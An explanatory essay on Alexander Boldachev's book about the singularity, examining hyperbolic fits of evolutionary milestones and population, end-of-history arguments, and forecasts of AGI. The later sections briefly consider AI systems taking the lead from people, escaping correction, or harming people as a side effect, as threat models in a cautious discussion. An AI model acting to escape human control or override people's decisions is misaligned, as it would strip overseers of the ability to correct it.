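# Alexander Boldachev's book "Финита ля история" on the singularity and the end of human history

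## What is the book, who wrote it and who has read it?

*Финита ля история* is a Russian-language book by the philosopher Alexander Boldachev. In it, he reportedly argues that the technological singularity ends human history. The singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), advances faster than people can follow or foresee.

The title plays on *finita la commedia*, "the comedy is over", an Italian phrase that Russians use when something ends badly or suddenly. In Mikhail Lermontov's novel *A Hero of Our Time*, Pechorin says it after killing a man in a duel. Boldachev replaces *commedia* with *история*, the Russian word for both "history" and "story".

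Very little about the book is certain beyond its title. A search by title, subtitle and author found no copy of the text, catalogue record or review. The search was short and the search tool handled the surname poorly, so this is weak evidence that nobody reviewed the book. The publisher, length and table of contents remain unknown, and the summary in the first sentence above should not be taken as Boldachev's own wording.

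The book may date from 2008, and its subtitle may be *Политико-культурно-экономическая сингулярность. Абсолютный кризис — оптимистические размышления* ("Political-cultural-economic singularity. Absolute crisis: optimistic reflections"). Both details come from memory, and no record confirms them. If the subtitle is genuine, it describes the singularity as political, cultural and economic and doesn't mention technology, so a reader who judged the book purely as a forecast about computers might miss part of it. It also calls the reflections optimistic, which readers would not expect of a book about the end of human history.

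In its usual technological sense, the term "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular. The blurb of a Russian edition of Vinge's 1993 essay on the subject, Vinge (2019), *Сингулярность*, summarizes its prediction that someone will create an intelligence greater than the human within thirty years, at which point our existing models will stop working and a new reality will take over. Kostina (2020), in *Цифровое общество* ("Digital Society"), traces the term to Vinge in 1983, defines it as the moment when the power of computers exceeds that of the human mind, and gives Kurzweil's date for it as 2045. If a computer outdid the human mind but people could still forecast fairly well what would happen next, the singularity would have arrived in Kostina's sense but not in Vinge's.

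As for the author, an Alexander Boldachev published two papers in 2025 on software for modelling how organisations work. He is probably the same man: the papers draw on phenomenology and the philosophy of language, and he gave an interview in 2020 to the journal *Philosophical Problems of IT & Cyberspace*. The identification is not certain, though, since neither paper's reference list includes the book. (The harpist Alexander Boldachev, born in 1990, is somebody else.)

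The more theoretical of the two papers, Boldachev (2025), *Subject-Event Ontology Without Global Time*, proposes an ontology, which in computing means a formal scheme for describing some part of the world. The established schemes he criticises describe objects whose properties change along a single shared timeline. Boldachev starts from events instead, and he defines an event as somebody's act of recording a difference they have noticed. In his running example, a painter can record "the fence is red" only if there is a template that includes colour and the painter has permission to use it. The template may also require the record to refer to an earlier inspection. The system uses these references instead of clocks to order events, so one event comes before another if the second refers back to it, directly or through a chain of other events. If somebody later finds that the fence is green,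 the system adds the new record and keeps the old one. Boldachev uses "history" to mean this accumulated log, which a computer can search.

His other paper, Boldachev (2025), *Executable Ontologies*, describes boldsea, a program that runs such templates directly as business processes. Each step becomes possible when its conditions hold. In the worked example, a customer can confirm an order only after a manager has accepted the offer. As of September 2025 the program was in beta, and its developers had tried it on contracts and distributed voting but had not run load tests.

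Boldachev's writing there about AI is mostly practical. He has language models draft process models from plain descriptions, and he wants to use the record of events as their long-term memory. His one larger forecast is a digital environment where autonomous AI agents, rather than isolated programs, interact through a shared, cryptographically secured store of knowledge. He gives no date for this and does not connect it with machines overtaking people.

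These papers are not reliable evidence of what the book argues. They address a different problem, and the earliest of his own writings that they cite is a 2015 Russian article on the "subject-event approach", which came seven years after the book if the 2008 date is right. His views on the future could have changed a good deal in that time.

The book's readership is even harder to establish. The natural place to look for citations is Russian academic work on the singularity. *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* ("The 21st-Century Singularity in the Context of Big History"; Korotayev, 2018) analyses the idea mathematically. *Общество эпохи антропоцена накануне технологической сингулярности* ("Society of the Anthropocene on the Eve of the Technological Singularity"; Sukhanova, 2023), a dissertation at Nizhny Novgorod, treats it as a matter of social and political philosophy.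 It is unclear whether either work cites Boldachev.

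## Is evolution accelerating towards a date in this century?

Boldachev's own argument on this point is unknown, but other writers have given checkable figures for the claim that evolution is speeding up towards a limit. They treat the growth of complexity from the first cells to modern society as one process, macroevolution, and list its major milestones, such as the origin of life and the invention of writing. The intervals between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades. If they keep shrinking in the same proportion, their total is finite, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur before a particular date. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, mention this long trend as one explanation for why so much is changing at once today.

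### The lists and the curve

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has several charts that plot each milestone's age against the time until the next one. One uses a 27-entry list by Theodore Modis, a researcher in Geneva. The list runs from the formation of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis puts five years before the present. The entries in between include the first flowering plants (139 million years ago), stone tools (2.2 million), agriculture (11,000) and the steam engine, which shares an entry with the French and American revolutions.

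At almost the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov was compiling his own list in Moscow. Its 20 entries begin with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and the oxygen crisis 1.5 billion years ago, when cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and poisoned many other microbes. The last two are the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

Panov also made the chart easier to interpret by plotting a rate in milestones per year. Kurzweil had plotted the wait for the next milestone, and the rate is one divided by that wait. For example, Panov dates the start of the modern period to about 1500 and the age of steam and electricity to about 1835. The wait is 335 years, so the rate in 1500 is 1/335 of a milestone per year.

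Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists:

rate = C / (t* − t)

Here t is the year, t* is the singularity date and C is a constant. He chose the t* that made the curve fit the points best. He also fitted an exponent on the denominator, in case the true curve was steeper or flatter, but dropped it when it came out almost exactly 1. The table gives his results and those for world population, discussed below. R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

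| Series | C | Exponent | Singularity date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov milestones | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |
| World population | 215,000 (population in millions) | 0.99 | 2027 | 0.996 |

Since the rate is one divided by the wait, a C of about 2 means that the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left before the singularity date. Two thousand years before that date, milestones come roughly once every thousand years, and two hundred years before it, once a century. Korotayev follows the same rule back to 2 billion years ago, when milestones came about once every billion years. For 1500, the curve fitted to Panov's list gives a wait of just under 300 years, compared with 335 on the list.

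Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. Each doubling of the rate takes half as long as the one before, so the rate becomes infinite at a specific date. If y is the rate, then dy/dt = y²/C, so doubling the rate makes it grow four times as fast. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve takes the same time for every doubling and never becomes infinite, so it has no singularity date. Korotayev is amused that Kurzweil explains a mathematical singularity with a hyperbolic graph a few pages after the milestone charts and doesn't notice that they have the same shape. The curve fitted to the list Kurzweil used gives a date of 2029, sixteen years before the 2045 he predicts.

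An example with invented numbers shows how billions of years can run out in so few steps. Suppose 4 billion years remain at the first milestone, and each new milestone leaves a third of the time that was left before it. Then 1.3 billion years remain after one more milestone, about 68,000 years after ten, and about 1.1 years after 20. After 30, about ten minutes remain, and infinitely many more milestones still have to fit into that time. The invented third is close to the real figure for Panov's list, since he calculated that each phase was 2.67 times shorter than the one before.

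### Do the milestones make the curve?

The lists may reflect the people who drew them up. Korotayev writes that when he first saw them he had "serious doubts" about the descriptions, the selection and the dates. Some of the entries are odd. Modis includes the first orangutan, and he puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, when the accepted date, which Panov uses, is 66 million. Another of his entries gives a single date of 430 million years ago for the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, though these events span some 200 million years.

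Wrong dates distort the curve less than one might expect, because its shape depends mainly on the spacing between events. People looking back from the year 2000 know the recent past in much more detail than the distant past, so they divide the twentieth century into decades but give the whole Palaeozoic one or two entries. The gaps between entries therefore grow roughly in proportion to distance from the present, which is enough to produce a hyperbola with its singularity date close to the present. Both lists also narrow towards the compilers' own relatives, from mammals to apes to humans. A list that followed insects instead might well have few entries for the last 30 million years.

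The R² of 0.999 is much weaker evidence for such a date than it sounds. The curve is fitted to logarithms, and the points run from billions of years down to decades, so a point can miss the curve by a wide margin and hardly affect R². On Panov's list, the wait between events ranges from 38% of the remaining time (between *Homo erectus* with fire and the first standardised stone tools) to 80% (between the spread of the apes and the first hominids), yet R² is still 0.999. By a rough calculation, 20 dates picked at random on a logarithmic scale over the same span would typically give an R² of about 0.96. The real lists are more regular than that, but people choosing "major" events tend to pick ones that stand well apart, which would make the spacing regular whether or not evolution was accelerating.

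Korotayev replies with the argument that changed his own mind. Modis and Panov each told him that they had not known of the other's work. They had no sources in common. Modis used Western sources in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 were Russian works or Russian translations. Their lists of events also differ a good deal. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both, and the lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten entries and Panov seven. Neither man had tried fitting this equation. Yet the two curves are nearly identical, with singularity dates two years apart.

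This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that a few bad dates are responsible. It doesn't rule out a shared habit of looking back, because both men made their lists within a couple of years of each other and stopped at the present. The pattern also wasn't quite new to Panov. He had described his phases as shrinking by a constant factor, which is the same curve taken in steps, though nothing suggests that he picked events to suit it. The disagreement between the lists may even count against the conclusion. If two rather different sets of events give the same curve, the curve is little evidence of which events happened, and it could come from the way people make such lists.

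The last points are especially questionable, and they largely determine the date. Calculating a rate for Panov's 1950 entry requires a next milestone, and Korotayev uses the fall of the communist bloc in 1991. Few biologists would consider that as important as the oxygen crisis. If the next milestone were instead the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the interval would be 72 years rather than 41, and the fitted singularity would move later.

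World population is better evidence, since nobody has to decide which events are important. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that population from the year 1 to 1958 had followed a curve of the same form. The curve became infinite at 2026.87, so they titled the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Korotayev admits that the near-perfect match with Panov's 2027 involves a lot of coincidence, but he thinks the two curves' shared form does not.

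His explanation is a feedback loop. More people means more inventors, whose technology then supports still more people. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations he relies on, found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, close to the 2.67 by which the waits shorten. Call this factor α, and let n be the number of milestones so far. Then population N equals k·αⁿ for some constant k. If N also equals C/(t* − t), taking logarithms gives

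n = constant − ln(t* − t) / ln α

and differentiating gives a milestone rate of (1/ln α)/(t* − t), which is the same hyperbola again. With α at 2.67 the constant on top should be about 1.02, only around half of the fitted values. Fomin traces most of the gap to a technicality: the fits assign each rate to the start of its interval, and using the middle brings the constant down towards 1.

So there is a reason why human history might have accelerated like this, but it is a weaker reason for the rest of the curve, because over a third of the entries on each list come before the first toolmakers, when there were no humans to invent anything. In earlier work, Korotayev and his colleagues found hyperbolic growth in biological evolution too, but two processes that follow similar equations are not necessarily the same process.

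### Does the curve continue?

Even if the acceleration is real, the equation must fail at some point before t*, because nothing can happen infinitely fast. A good fit to the past doesn't show when that will happen, or whether the curve is a true hyperbola or the first half of an S-curve, which also steepens until its inflection point and then levels off.

The population curve has already failed as a forecast. It gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, when there were about 3.7 billion, but 17.9 billion for 2015, when there were about 7.4 billion. Growth left the curve in the early 1970s as birth rates fell, about a decade after von Foerster's paper and half a century before his date. When that Friday came last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

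Other predicted dates have also passed. According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that a singularity in human history would come in 1921, or in 2025 by a second method. A calculation from data on world economic output gave 2005. Panov calculated 2004 from the same list that Korotayev used to calculate 2027, so the choice of method alone can move the date by 23 years. Panov soon began studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

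Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity either, although his abstract could be misread as predicting one. He reads t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which macroevolution slows over the long term. He thinks this slowing began decades before t*, as it did with population, and he puts the turn in population and economic growth at about 1973. Modis also sees an inflection, around 2000. David LePoire, another writer on these trends, suggests possible causes of the slowdown, including costlier energy and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics.

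Korotayev's evidence for this slowdown comes from population and economic figures and studies of technical progress, none later than 2018, rather than from the milestone lists. Each list has only two entries from 1950 onwards, and the curve fits them well, so the lists show no slowdown if we trust the fit up to its last point. Korotayev has a strong case that the curve had to bend, but his case that it had already bent for technology is more open to revision.

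Nazaretyan (2017), by contrast, takes the extrapolation seriously in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*. He cites independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers, which in his view all place a decisive branching of humanity's path around the middle of this century. Korotayev checked the original works and did not find this agreement. Graeme Snooks, the Australian, never calculated a singularity date. Kurzweil, the American, believed his curve was exponential, and Panov, the Russian, calculated a date of 2004. Korotayev's own fits don't give the middle of the century either.

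The curve gives dates near enough to test. Starting from 1991 and keeping Panov's ratio and the 2027 date, the next milestones should have come in about 2013, 2022 and 2025, with several more in 2026, each comparable to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. Even someone very impressed by recent AI would struggle to name that many. ChatGPT fits the 2022 date, but this is weak evidence because people who already know the curve can usually find an event to fit it.

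The feedback between people and inventions may be the most useful part of this work for thinking about the future. If a growing population drove the acceleration, that feedback began to weaken about fifty years ago. It could strengthen again if machines did the inventing, since people can build machines far faster than they can raise children. This is close to what Vinge had in mind. Evidence for it would have to come from what machines can do now, not from the dates of stone tools and empires.

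## Would the singularity end human history, and what would become of people?

Even if machines took over inventing, human history would not obviously be over. "The end of human history" could mean that people die out, that they live on in a society that no longer changes, or that society keeps changing but something other than people drives the change. Boldachev's reported thesis fits any of these, and they imply very different lives for people alive at the time.

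### What would end?

The best-known "end of history" is about politics rather than machines. In 1989, as the Cold War was ending, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that Western liberal democracy had emerged as "the final form of human government", a phrase quoted by Styś in *Hard Times and Ends of Eras*. He meant that a contest between ideas about how to govern had ended, though elections, wars and inventions could all continue. A writer in Anthropoetics, a journal at UCLA, describes life after this end of history as "pleasant but boring", unless an asteroid strikes.

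The singularity is almost the opposite of Fukuyama's "end of history". Fukuyama thought the biggest political question was settled, so the future was fairly predictable in outline, whereas Vinge thought our existing models would stop working. If machines took power from elected governments, liberal democracy would not have been the final form of government, and Fukuyama would be wrong. Fukuyama's argument gives Boldachev little support, even though they both use the phrase.

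Russian philosophers have used the phrase more broadly. Fatenkov (2024), in *Пародийный характер постистории* ("The Parodic Character of Post-History"), finds two main versions of the idea. He associates the optimistic one with Hegel and the pessimistic one with the last writings of the religious philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, which include a story about the Antichrist. Boldachev's subtitle, if genuine, combines the two, since it describes the book as optimistic reflections on an absolute crisis.

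Kiselev (2026), in *О «конце истории» как проблеме историософии* ("On the 'End of History' as a Problem of Historiosophy"), treats history as two processes, the making of society and the making of the human being. The second includes moral formation, which he places in a sphere beyond nature. The distinction is useful even to readers who don't believe in such a sphere. Machines could take over much of the making of society, such as drafting laws and running companies. But a person doesn't become honest by having a machine act honestly for them, so it is harder to see how machines could take over moral formation.

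### Are machines overtaking people?

The simplest argument that the singularity would end human history has three steps. First, machines become better than people at developing new technology. Second, machines, rather than people, decide what happens next. Third, human history lasts only as long as people make those decisions, so it ends. Boldachev may have argued quite differently.

Recent work mostly concerns whether machines will surpass people. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) make the boldest forecast, in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The World Stands on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity"). Askar Akaev is a physicist and former president of Kyrgyzstan, and Korotayev fitted the milestone curves. They put the probability of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities,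 by 2027–2029 close to one, because these dates coincide, surprisingly in their view, with the dates of the evolutionary singularity.

This is a poor reason for near-certainty. The curve's dates come from events like the spread of the apes and the fall of the communist bloc, and we can learn very little from those about how hard AGI is to build. Two forecasts that agree support each other only if both depend on the thing being forecast. AGI may well arrive in those years, which begin next month, but if it does, the people who based their forecasts on AI itself should get the credit.

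The forecast is also in tension with Korotayev's earlier views. In *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, an IQ.HSE interview from the time of the coronavirus pandemic, he said the idea that accelerating progress will escape human control and pass to AI was "wrong", because acceleration naturally gives way to deceleration. The two positions are compatible, since AGI could arrive on schedule and the wider acceleration could still fade afterwards. But he used to treat the singularity date as a sign of a bend in the curve, and he and his co-authors now expect a fundamental change in the mechanism of human evolution. The enormous improvement in AI since the interview is a good reason to change his mind, and a better one than the matching dates.

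AI research is a better place to look for evidence. If AI helped to build better AI, which then helped still more, this feedback could replace a growing population of human inventors. It would be evidence of such feedback if a company found that its models were improving twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Even that would be far from a runaway. A one-off gain could double the pace, and so could exponential or hyperbolic growth. A second doubling would be much better evidence than the first, particularly if it took half as long, as it would under hyperbolic growth. Progress is also easiest to measure on tasks where somebody has already decided what counts as success, whereas much of leadership consists of deciding what is worth doing.

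If AI made economic growth itself run away, the result would be an economic singularity, a possibility that the Russian economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov examined in 2025. The basic mechanism is easy to write down. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that machines do all the research. Better technology raises output, and output pays for more machine researchers, so the number of researchers grows in proportion to A. If each researcher raises A by a fixed percentage per year, then

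dA/dt = cA²

where c is a constant. This is the same hyperbola as before, with machines in place of people.

If improvements become harder to find as technology advances, the equation's exponent falls below 2, and at 1 or lower there is no singularity date. Some of the work may also have to wait for people, or for slow steps such as clinical trials and construction. If machines could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

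Even runaway growth would not determine who was in charge. People could keep their votes and shares while the economy grew a hundredfold, or they could lose both and the economy could then barely grow.

### Does human history need people in the lead?

People can lead others who are more able, as heads of state do when they direct physicists and generals who understand the work far better than they do. But a president can ask other physicists to check the first one's advice, and physicists are people with roughly the same needs as the president. People might have neither safeguard with an AI that works faster than anyone can follow. They would lose the lead to machines that surpassed them if they failed to control the machines, or if they handed over one decision after another because the machines decided better. This handover would require no malice and might happen without a dramatic moment.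 But a faster pace of AI research wouldn't establish that people would lose control, which is a separate premise.

Nazaretyan's *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, an earlier version of the article that gave the mid-century date, contains material that bears on whether human history would end if people lost the lead. He describes leadership in human development as passing from one region to another over many thousands of years. He credits Australia with the first cave pictures, the first boats and the first stone tools with polished blades, and gives the lead in recent centuries to Europe and then North America. The history of Aboriginal Australians continued after the lead moved elsewhere, and it continued after British settlement began in 1788, when they also lost much of the control over their own lives.

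In each of those cases, however, the lead passed to other people. Nazaretyan treats humanity as a whole as the thing that evolves, so none of his examples involves humanity losing the lead. Chimpanzees may be a closer comparison. They still form alliances and fight neighbouring groups, but people largely decide whether their forests survive. It would make some sense to call a similar arrangement for humans "the end of history".

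Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. If "human history" means the part of macroevolution that people lead, it ends by definition when they stop leading, and nothing follows about how they live afterwards. If it means what people do and what happens to them, it ends only if they die out or at least lose any say over the things that matter to them. An author could easily prove the harmless claim but leave readers believing the frightening one, so the first thing to check in Boldachev's book is whether he does this.

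To conclude that the singularity would cause human extinction, one must also assume that machines would kill people, deliberately or as a side effect, and that nobody could stop them. Faster technology normally changes society, so the most plausible way for social change to end is for machines to run human affairs so tightly that no group of people can alter them.

### What would become of people?

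Kurzweil, whose 2024 book is titled *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, thinks people will merge with the AI that overtakes them. He imagines human minds eventually running on computers. In his view, people are the only species that overcomes its biological limits and changes itself, so a merged person would carry on human history.

But it matters how much of the merged person is the original. If someone's thinking is 1% brain and 99% machine, and the machine part makes nearly every decision, the brain has lost the lead as surely as it would to a separate machine. A mind copied into a computer might be a new person who remembers being the old one. Some people will be unable to afford the merger or will not want it. Sarosiek, in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds Kurzweil's book thought-provoking but too idealistic, and says it neglects the ethical, social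 and existential dilemmas of such large changes.

Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev also want people and AI to work together. They describe the singularity as a period of bifurcation, limited to 15–20 years, in which humanity's development can take different branches. If AGI arrives in 2027–2029 and the period starts then, it will end between 2042 and 2049. A "symbiosis" of people and AI, leading development in every field, would put humanity on the progressive branch.

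People would then still share the lead, so human history would continue even in the narrow sense. But the partnership would be hard to sustain. If AI keeps improving and people stay much as they are, the human share of the work shrinks every year, and people who were essential in 2030 could be a formality by 2045. They might keep a veto anyway, as shareholders do in companies they couldn't run, but this would depend on laws and on control of the machines, since people's usefulness would no longer protect them.

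Nazaretyan makes the outcome depend on self-restraint. His law of "techno-humanitarian balance" holds that the more powerful a society's technology is, the better it must restrain its own behaviour in order to survive. He writes it as

Sᵢ = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

Sᵢ is internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making. R is the quality of its cultural regulation, and T is its technological power. Both functions rise, so more technology makes a society less stable unless regulation keeps up. A society with much more regulation than technology is very stable but may stagnate, and he gives medieval China as an example. He adds that technology helps societies withstand external shocks, such as changes in climate. A rich industrial country can get through a drought that would have ruined an ancient kingdom, but a few bad decisions by its leaders can do far more damage than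 they could have done in that kingdom.

Boldachev traces the problem to the first toolmakers. Wild animals with more dangerous natural weapons tend to have stronger instincts against killing their own species. Stone choppers upset this balance, and he says *Homo habilis* in the Olduvai Gorge used them to crush one another's skulls. In his account, the groups that survived had developed irrational fears, including a fear of revenge by the dead, that held back violence within the group. Later societies faced the same problem with better weapons. He thinks new power tends to make people feel omnipotent and eager for "small victorious wars", so restraint often weakens when a society needs more of it.

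The prehistory is speculative, but he also makes a statistical argument. He defines a "bloodshed ratio" as the average number of killings per unit of time, including those from wars, political repression and everyday violence, divided by population. He finds that it has fallen over the millennia, though unevenly, even as weapons have become deadlier and people have lived closer together. He doubts that people have become less aggressive by nature, since crowding tends to make them more so, and concludes that culture explains the decline. He also points out that, according to Chinese historians, 60 to 100 million people died in the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion in the nineteenth century, though Europeans tend to see the twentieth as uniquely bloody.

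The equation is hard to test because he gives no independent way to measure R. If we judge how well regulated a society was by whether it survived, no outcome could contradict the law. The falling death rate is better evidence, but it is an average, which can fall for centuries while the worst possible war becomes deadlier.

There is a more serious problem with relying on the pattern in future. Nazaretyan thinks the balance worked by selection, with societies that couldn't handle their tools collapsing while others carried on. A civilisation that covers the whole planet and shares the same dangerous technology has no other society to carry on if it collapses, so our ancestors' survival of earlier crises is weak evidence that we will survive this one.

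With a stone chopper or a bomb, it is enough to restrain the person who holds it, but an AI that acts on its own would need restraints built into it. Its makers would have to check whether those restraints worked before the AI became too powerful to correct.

Nazaretyan expects several possible futures to branch off around the middle of the century, and which one humanity takes may depend on whether self-restraint keeps up with technology. He thinks such restraint includes overcoming large group identities and the religious and quasi-religious ideologies that divide people into friends and foes. That is a lot to ask in a few decades, but a more modest version might be enough for AI, since rival countries can keep their identities and still agree on limits that each can check. Without such an agreement, each has a reason to build AI faster than it can make it safe, for fear that the other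 will get there first.
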